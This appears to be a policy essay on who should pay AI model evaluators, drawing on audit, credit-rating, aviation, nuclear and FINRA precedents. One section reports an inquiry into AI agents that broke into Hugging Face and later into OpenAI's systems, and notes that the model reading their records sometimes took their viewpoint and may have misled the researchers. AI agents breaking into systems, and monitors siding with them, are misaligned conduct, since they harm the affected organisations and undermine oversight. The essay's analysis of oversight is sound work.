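Anthropic pays Accenture to test its models and can end the arrangement when it likes. A tester in that position has to think about the next contract while writing up the current test. Suppose a contract is worth $2 million a year and has a 90% chance of renewal after a favourable report, but only a 50% chance after a damaging one. A damaging report would then cost the tester $800,000 in expected income the following year. This gives the tester a reason to soften its report even if the developer never offers a bribe or makes a threat.

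Companies in many other industries choose and pay the people who check them, including those who audit accounts, rate bonds and certify food. The best evidence on how this affects the results comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

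The rules already contained safeguards. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

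Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
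- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file such a false reading, a fall of about 80%.

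The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference held when the researchers compared each firm's work under one system with its work under the other. Under the new system, the plant neither chose nor paid its auditor, and somebody might check the auditor's work.

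Plants in the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an honest report.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Separating their effects would have required more groups of plants, such as one with random assignment but no re-checks. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

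The changes probably depended on one another. Re-checks would have done little if plants still chose their auditors, since auditors with a reputation for leniency would still have won business. Without re-checks, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor. And randomly assigned auditors would not have taken real measurements if the fee was too low to cover them.

About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in the first year, so the new payment system did nothing about plants that avoided auditing. The researchers had also raised the pool's money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a charge to fund it.

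### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two biggest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

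*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after S&P began charging bond issuers. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it should have affected both agencies.

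After companies became its customers, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds expected to bring in higher fees or with lower credit quality, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. The increases could have an innocent explanation, since companies may have begun sharing more information with S&P, and some may have deserved a better rating all along. But better information would not obviously limit the increases to those bonds.

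Later research that Duflo and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a bigger gap between their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that worked closer to the business side, and that the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

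The bias in ratings was much milder than the false reporting in Gujarat. Ratings are public, and a default eventually exposes a bad one, which gives an agency some reason to be careful. Evaluations of AI models fall somewhere between these two cases. Attackers or researchers may find a flaw that a tester missed, but if the public never sees the full report, the tester's reputation may not suffer.

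### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes delegation further by letting manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying a new aircraft on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role when the company was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and FAA engineers did not have full information about the change when they certified the aircraft.

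Boeing paid the employees who checked its work on the FAA's behalf, and some of them felt pressure from the company. In a 2016 internal survey described in the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. Outside testers with no ties to Boeing might have resisted the pressure better, but someone at the FAA would still have needed to know that MCAS deserved the testers' attention.

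Congress responded in 2020 with a law that keeps delegation but gives the FAA a say in which employees a manufacturer appoints, and requires the agency to review critical design features itself before delegating work on them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head had told senators that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year.

An AI regulator could gradually end up in the FAA's position. If it hired outside evaluators to do all the testing, its own staff would stop running tests, and after a few years they might not be able to tell a thorough report from a weak one.

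### How private AI evaluators are funded

METR, the nonprofit with staff based at Anthropic, gets most of its funding from donations. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees is stricter than it used to be. Barnes, METR's founder, earlier described being open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

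In August 2026 METR reported that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, seven times the most that Congress let CAISI spend from its 2026 appropriation, though donors may pay the money over several years. A small part of METR's funding is public money from AISI and from the European AI Office, which pays METR for technical advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

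Apollo Research charges the companies it tests. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says it generally asks for the market rate. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, accepts no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

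In January 2026 Apollo changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to build tools for monitoring AI agents, aimed first at the leading developers and users of those agents. Philanthropists still pay for some of its research and governance, and it has reserved board seats for directors who can put the mission ahead of other considerations.

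Apollo's monitoring business creates a second conflict of interest. A developer that dislikes an evaluation could stop buying Apollo's monitoring software while still hiring it as an evaluator. American financial auditors faced a similar problem when they sold consulting services to the companies they audited, and regulators restricted those sales in 2003. Apollo's rule on fees covers the evaluation contract, but it can't remove Apollo's incentive to stay on good terms with a big customer.

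The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives. It took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI has received a donation from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes safety standards and wants auditors to check whether companies meet them.

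Insurers could become important customers for these tests, and Brundage expects investors to want them too. Their interests resemble those of the investors who once bought ratings from S&P. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident wants to know about flaws beforehand. But it will care mostly about the losses it covers, and the worst AI disasters may be too large for anyone to insure.

All of this is still a small part of the testing that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 system cards (the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks), traced 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran them. It found that the developers had run 68% themselves, which leaves about 166 for everyone else. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some took money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

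The study also found that a few funders support most of this work. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists on its website a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the same foundation recommended almost $2.2 million for Apollo. An evaluator that relies on grants doesn't need to please a developer, but several evaluators could lose funding together if one foundation changed its priorities.

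### Control without payment

An evaluator that refuses a fee still depends on the company if the company controls the model. METR's older agreements required it to get the developer's approval for some of its evaluation reports. It dropped that condition for a pilot in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed it their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them.

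The four companies could still decide which non-public facts about themselves appeared in the report. METR marked a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report left out some interesting supporting details without a note. Each company also saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to block it.

METR took no fee from OpenAI for its August 2026 inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, though its researchers used about $400,000 worth of free model credits.

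OpenAI's influence probably came from the records of what the agents did, which METR could not have bought from anyone else, rather than from the credits. The credits were worth less than 0.6% of the $71 million that METR's donors had just promised, so METR could have paid for them.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. According to METR, the agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. They left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, what OpenAI planned to fix, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The report therefore offers a great deal of information about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI was careless.

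The researchers could not run the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. According to The Decoder, METR had said a month earlier that a thorough inquiry needs, among other things, the ability to run every model involved and search its training data. METR got neither for the main model, but it did get unredacted reasoning records, most with small gaps, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers.

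OpenAI was fairly generous in other ways. The team started with about 285 records, and after it pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and provided roughly a thousand more. The team had no right to demand evidence, so it was lucky that OpenAI was willing to do this.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report before publication. The private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI made no other important redactions except those noted in the report.

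The researchers admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. METR worried about losing access, for itself and for others, much as a paid auditor worries about losing a fee, and had to make some of the same judgments.

The free credits caused a subtler problem. The team relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. With its own money, METR could have used another developer's model, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system read its most sensitive records. A regulator could avoid that by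 running an open model on its own computers.

### The case for letting companies pay

Fees have advantages. A developer with a model ready to release can hire a private evaluator within days, while a public body may take months to fill one vacancy. Steady income from fees also lets the evaluator train people and build tests before the next model arrives. Apollo could reasonably reply to its critics that free testing isn't realistic at the scale now needed.

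The evaluators need this money largely because they compete with AI companies for staff. Barnes described fundraising as one of the limits on METR's hiring, given what those companies pay. METR has since raised far more, but few organisations have its reputation. A new evaluator without famous supporters may have to charge fees or close.

Public bodies can't replace private evaluators soon. CAISI ran on about $10 million in appropriations in 2026. If it had to do every test itself, most models would get a shallow test or none. A somewhat biased evaluator who spends three weeks on a model may find more than a neutral one who spends an afternoon.

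Fees don't guarantee a lenient report. A developer may want the truth, because an undetected flaw could lead to a lawsuit or public embarrassment. This motive is strongest when the developer uses the evaluation to find problems before release, and weaker when it mainly needs a report to show a regulator, a court or the public, because a pass is then valuable whether or not the model is safe.

The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, argues for outside tests in terms that better fit the first purpose. It describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's findings, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise "in appropriate contexts", which the Forum's members would presumably choose.

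### California's certified verifiers

California lets AI companies pay their testers but will regulate those testers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI models. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, but the agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria and application rules.

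The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The verifier must manage its conflicts of interest and stay free of the company's control. It must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes in its funding. The agency must develop procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent facts or lack independence. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

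These rules leave the main problem in place. The ban on result-based fees would stop a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the developer could still hire a different tester the next year, which caused the $800,000 loss in the example. New York's attorney general reached a similar agreement with the rating agencies in 2008, requiring payment up front so that an agency would get its money whatever it concluded. The agencies still had a reason to please issuers, because they wanted to rate the issuers' next bonds.

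Gujarat's old system also had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client, and a threat to remove dishonest ones. It still produced false reports in 29% of audits. The threat meant little because the regulator rarely had independent readings to compare with the auditor's. SB 813 has the same gap, since it doesn't require the agency to repeat any tests and came with no appropriation to pay for them.

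Developers don't have to use a verifier. The law's main incentive to use one is that if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit carried out to the recognised standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. That could persuade more companies to commission audits, but it also makes a favourable audit more valuable and gives a company with a risky model a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier.

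SB 813 could still be a useful foundation. California will have a list of qualified verifiers and some information about who funds them, and a later law could provide for assigning those verifiers to companies or re-checking their work.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed something closer to the Gujarat reforms. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by policy researchers Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, calls for a federal body that would accredit private auditors, help finance them through an industry fee, and choose which auditor tests which company. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so private auditors under government oversight may be safer from political pressure than government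 testers.

| | New system in Gujarat | SB 813 | Clearinghouse proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | Researchers, at random | The company | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The company, at market rates | An industry fee |
| Does anyone repeat the tests? | Yes, 20% of readings | Not required | Not among the four main recommendations |
| Can a company stay out? | Not legally, though about 30% of plants filed no audit in the first year | Yes | Yes, the fee is opt-in |
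| Source | Duflo and colleagues | GovBuddy | Federation of American Scientists |

The clearinghouse would remove the developer's power to reward a friendly auditor. Companies would choose whether to join, though, and this is the scheme's weakest feature. A developer with poor safeguards would have more to fear from an auditor it hadn't picked than one with good safeguards, but it could stay out and hire its own, and the public might not notice the difference. Making the scheme compulsory would fix that, but would require a law and someone to enforce it.

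Assigning auditors neutrally is also harder in AI than in pollution. Any certified team in Gujarat could measure the same wastewater, while someone who tests for biological weapons may know little about network attacks. A clearinghouse would have to pick auditors at random within each specialty. If a specialty had only one competent auditor, the company would know in advance who it would get, and over time the two could become as dependent on each other as they are now.

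Developers would also worry about giving an unreleased model to an outsider they hadn't chosen. Even METR, an experienced evaluator, has disclosed two security incidents from 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Accreditation would have to cover security as well as skill, and the most sensitive models might have to be tested at the developer's own offices.

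### Repeating a sample of the tests

Government re-tests would be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to add to a system in which companies pay their testers. If private evaluators tested 36 models a year, having a public body re-test a fifth of them, or about seven, would cost roughly $3.6 million a year at IFP's prices.

Re-testers would have one advantage over the engineering colleges in Gujarat. Pollution varies from day to day, so a second reading could differ from an honest first one. A model can stay exactly the same if the company keeps a copy, so re-testers who get past a safeguard that the evaluator had called sound can prove it. The law would have to require the company to keep that copy, and it should also cover internal models, because outsiders couldn't repeat anything after OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face case.

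An evaluator could miss a flaw through bad luck or lack of skill rather than favouritism, so the public body would also need to see the evaluator's records of what it tried and how long it spent.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter leniency. Suppose the public body re-tests a fifth of the models and finds a hidden flaw in 70% of those that have one. A lenient evaluator then has a 14% chance of being caught. If leniency is worth $800,000 in expected contracts, the penalty has to exceed about $5.7 million to outweigh that gain. An evaluator with five contracts of $2 million a year would lose $10 million a year if it lost its licence, which should be enough. An evaluator with only one such contract would lose $2 million a year, and might take the risk if it didn't expect to be in business for long.

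If a clearinghouse assigned the evaluators and paid them from a pool, the $800,000 would disappear, and even a small penalty could keep most of them honest. An evaluator like Apollo could still lose sales of its monitoring tools, so the clearinghouse would need a rule about evaluators' other business with the companies they test. Under any of these arrangements, the public body would need its own skilled testers, because re-testers less capable than the original evaluator would miss the same flaws.

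## How should the money be raised?

A public body that re-tests private evaluators' work, or places its own staff inside AI companies, needs funding that those companies can't withdraw. The money could come from an appropriation, a levy or a fee for each review. The government could also leave the work to a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry pays for and a public agency supervises.

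Any funding source has to bring in enough money, even when releases slow down or a large payer leaves. It should not give companies or the politicians in office a way to punish the regulator for an unwelcome finding. It also has to hold up in court, since every large developer can afford to sue.

### Appropriations, and the order to stop publishing

Appropriations are the safest choice legally. Congress can clearly spend tax money on testing AI models, and companies pay no fee that they could challenge. The drawback is that Congress has so far provided little money, at most $10 million for CAISI in 2026.

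Politicians can also control a body without touching its budget, as CAISI's year showed. In May 2026, a month after the White House forced out the center's new director, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

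That order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He said the center's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them.

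Some findings have to stay secret, but a general pause on publishing also covers harmless ones. The center was still not publishing in November. The pause did not require cutting its funding.

A different legal form might not have helped much. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies. Gadinis (2026) concludes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. Even if an AI regulator had its own income, the president could still fire its director.

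Appropriations have had some success, though. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the center carried on testing, even though many people had expected the Trump administration to turn it away from safety work. Britain also funds AISI with public money, and AISI still publishes findings on named models. CAISI's silence therefore has more to do with this White House than with appropriations in general.

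### New York's levy

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge large AI developers for the cost of overseeing them. The levy applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars such a company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the oversight costs.

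The law's one-sentence formula requires the Department of Financial Services to charge the companies "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. But the law doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. The new office could choose revenue, computing power, an equal split or something else, and the choice could make a company's bill many times larger or smaller.

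The sums will probably be small at first, because the office mainly receives reports. Developers must tell it about serious incidents within 72 hours and normally send it a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models. If the office had ten staff at IFP's all-in cost of $350,000 each, it would need $3.5 million a year, or $700,000 from each of five developers. The levy would grow if the office took on more work under the act, but the act doesn't require it to test models.

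A company that doesn't pay faces a penalty equal to the amount it owes, which alone would not deter a large developer. The ban on operating in New York without paying is a stronger deterrent. The levy's main weakness is that it would end if a court struck down the act it depends on. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names New York's as a likely target.

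### A federal bill with a much smaller fee

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its registration rules closely resemble New York's, but its fee covers far less. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers pay only the cost of registering them. Registration involves processing forms and publishing a list, which a few clerks could do.

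The bill would give a new Commerce Department official much harder jobs as well. The official would write rules for companies' safety plans, license private verifiers and review reports of serious incidents. The department could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would require people who could judge the evidence quickly. The bill appropriates no money for any of this. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had circulated in June included $100 million a year and fees to recover the center's costs.

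The companies would pay for most of the checking. Each large developer would hire an outside auditor every year, and the very largest would also hire a licensed verifier. A developer could choose its auditor but could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. Congress's audit office would report each year on how independent the verifiers were.

The July text would also have overridden state laws on the same subjects, probably including the duties that New York's levy pays for. Trahan has since revised the bill. By early December, Congress had two other serious proposals, a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

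### What happened to Europe's platform fee

The EU already charges large technology companies a levy, though not for AI. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It estimates its costs for the year and divides them among the companies according to their number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. The first year's fees came to about €45 million.

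The cap protects companies from bills they can't afford, but it means that a platform with no profit pays nothing, however many people use it. Meta complained that profitable companies therefore had to pay a disproportionate share.

Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court over their fees and won in September 2025. The EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in them. The law required the method to be set out in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court did not object to the levy itself, and it kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, which gave the Commission time to adopt the method properly. The Commission called this a purely formal correction.

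New York could run into similar trouble if its office sent invoices using a formula it had never formally adopted. The office has the power to make rules, so it could adopt the formula by rule before sending the first bills.

American courts have been fairly tolerant of levies that Congress has clearly authorised. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the charge that telephone companies pay to subsidise service in poor and rural areas, even though the Federal Communications Commission sets the rate and a private company helps administer it. Agencies have less freedom without such a law. In 1974 the court ruled that an agency relying on a general fee statute could charge companies for the value they received but not for benefits to the public. AI testing mostly benefits the public, so a federal levy would need its own statute.

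### Nuclear regulators and their payers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has raised most of its budget from the industry since the early 1990s. It charges a little over $300 an hour for licence reviews and inspections of particular plants. Every licence holder also pays an annual fee, around $5 million for a power reactor, and these fees cover most of the rest. The agency now recovers roughly $800 million of its annual budget of more than $900 million. Congress excludes some work from the charges, such as developing rules for new kinds of reactor.

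This shows that an industry can fund a large technical regulator. Because more than 90 power reactors pay the NRC, it can also lose one without losing much of its income. But a levy gives companies a strong interest in how much their regulator spends. When several plants closed in the 2010s, the remaining owners stood to pay more for the same agency, and they lobbied for a smaller one. The NRC's budget fell from over $1 billion in 2014 to about $850 million in 2021, and a 2019 law capped the annual charge on reactors. Some of the cut made sense, because companies had built far fewer new reactors than the agency had expected.

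The levy didn't free the NRC from politicians either. The fees go to the Treasury, and Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the following month he fired one of its commissioners.

### Sharing $100 million among five developers

An AI levy would have far fewer than 90 payers, so the choice of formula matters much more. The table divides a $100 million levy among five imaginary developers with combined AI revenue of $100 billion. The percentages in brackets are each developer's bill as a share of its AI revenue.

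| Developer | AI revenue | Share of training compute | Levy by revenue | Levy by compute | Equal levy | By revenue, no share above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50bn | 30% | $50m (0.10%) | $30m (0.06%) | $20m (0.04%) | $30m (0.06%) |
| B | $30bn | 25% | $30m (0.10%) | $25m (0.08%) | $20m (0.07%) | $30m (0.10%) |
| C | $15bn | 30% | $15m (0.10%) | $30m (0.20%) | $20m (0.13%) | $30m (0.20%) |
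| D | $4bn | 10% | $4m (0.10%) | $10m (0.25%) | $20m (0.50%) | $8m (0.20%) |
| E | $1bn | 5% | $1m (0.10%) | $5m (0.50%) | $20m (2.00%) | $2m (0.20%) |
| Budget lost if A leaves | | | 50% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

Dividing the levy by revenue charges every company the same share of its revenue, but half the budget then comes from A. The regulator would depend on A far more than the thrift supervisor depended on Washington Mutual. Equal shares spread that risk best, but E would pay 50 times as large a share of its revenue as A. That would discourage new competitors and could lead some to stay just below the payment threshold.

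Training compute is probably a better guide than revenue to how much testing a developer's models need. But companies treat it as a trade secret, and a fee based on it would give them a reason to understate it, so the regulator would have to audit their figures. Companies could also shift computing from training a model to running it when it answers questions, which the fee formula might not count.

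Capping any one developer's share at 30% reduces the reliance on A as much as the compute formula does, and accountants can check revenue much more easily than compute. The cap would double what the smaller companies, C, D and E, owe under the plain revenue formula, but their bills would still be only 0.2% of revenue.

A revenue formula also needs a rule for whose revenue counts. New York includes affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large. If its levy did the same, and C belonged to a group with $400 billion in sales, C would owe $82.5 million and A $10.3 million. The regulator would depend on C for more than four-fifths of its budget.

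Europe's cap, which limits the fee to 0.05% of net income, would work badly here. At that rate, raising $100 million would require the developers to have combined profits of $200 billion. If C's parent earned $100 billion and the other four made losses, the levy could raise at most $50 million. Companies can lose money for years while building very capable models, so a cap based on profits would exempt from the levy some of the developers that need the most testing.

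A levy on AI development spending would avoid that problem. The FRONTIER Act already uses this spending, along with revenue, to decide which developers are large. But its definition includes spending on security and evaluation, so a levy on the same base would charge companies slightly more for working on safety. A statute could exclude those items, but companies would then have a reason to classify other spending as safety work.

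### What a fee per review would reward

To raise $100 million a year from 36 reviews, a regulator would have to charge about $2.8 million for each. If developers released only 24 models the next year, the regulator would lose a third of its income. That could easily happen if companies agreed to slow down for safety reasons, and the regulator would still need its staff during the slowdown.

A flat fee pays a tester the same for two days of work as for ten, so it rewards quick reviews. Developers would have a reason to combine releases or describe a major change as a minor update. A $2.8 million fee would be negligible for a large company, but it would be 0.28% of developer E's annual revenue.

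An agency that charges by the hour, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does for licence reviews, earns more when a review takes longer, so companies suspect it of dawdling. In 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to enforce its new deadlines by capping the hourly fees it could collect. A review that ran past the cap would cost the agency money, which gives reviewers another reason to finish before they have answered every question.

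Neither kind of fee pays for work that no company requests. DeepSeek did not ask CAISI to look for flaws in its models, and a developer would rarely volunteer to pay for an investigation into an accident or into a model it used only internally. Fees per review could cover part of the cost of testing before release, but the rest of the regulator's work would need another source of funding.

### A FINRA for AI

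The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The law requires almost every firm that deals with the public to join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them, while the SEC supervises it and approves its rules.

Member firms pay FINRA well over $1 billion a year, based on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume, plus charges for particular services. FINRA doesn't count on fines when it sets its budget, which removes one reason to impose them. The firms elect some of the board, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, but board members from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it.

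In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would pay for it and at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* says that Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

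Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was already considering an independent regulator that would take advice from the industry. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but work on it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September, Gadinis still described the idea as the Treasury's position.

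Since then, the administration appears to have focused on the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed at the end of September. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This creates work for private evaluators but does not set up a body to choose, pay or check them.

An executive order would have been a weak foundation anyway. FINRA can make firms join and pay because of a law Congress passed, whereas an order could probably do little more than invite AI companies to take part. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan could start with an order, but the compulsory stage would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

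FINRA's legal position has also become less secure. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body can't use that much government power unsupervised. A private AI regulator that blocked a model would face the same objection. The company would need a quick appeal to a public agency, and the agency would need enough technical staff to decide it.

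Dario Amodei wants a public regulator instead, modelled on the FAA, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios says the two men differ mainly over who holds the authority. A federal agency would have a firmer legal basis for stopping a release. A body like FINRA could hire faster and set pay outside federal scales, which could matter a great deal when recruiting from AI companies.

### Who should pay for the standards?

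In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could work. But they argue that no money from AI companies should pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, and that the industry should instead pay for shared testing tools. They compare industry funding of evaluators with bond issuers' payments to the credit rating agencies.

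The comparison with rating agencies is only partly fair. A bond issuer could take its business to another agency, whereas a brokerage firm can't easily leave FINRA. A compulsory charge removes much of the threat of lost business that made rating agencies eager to please. The companies could still influence the standards through seats on the board, or because the body relied on them for information.

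FINRA's rule that outsiders must outnumber industry governors may not prevent this. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that public members can acquire their own conflicts of interest over time, so the board's priorities drift even though outsiders keep their majority. Brokerage also has thousands of firms with different interests, and small firms have their own seats on FINRA's board. If five AI developers wanted easier tests, there might be no other member firms to disagree with them.

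Paying for standards with public money would not be very expensive. IFP's plan for an equipped CAISI has 70 people developing standards and evaluations. At the plan's full cost of $456,000 per post, they would need about $32 million a year. That figure includes building tests as well as defining what counts as a pass, so the part that needs public money would be smaller, though it could still be more than CAISI's whole appropriation for 2026.

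Gadinis offers accounting as a better model than FINRA. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it for more than 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it changed, and in 2001 a new board, independent of the industry that paid for it, replaced the committee. Board members gave up their jobs at accounting firms and took full-time salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

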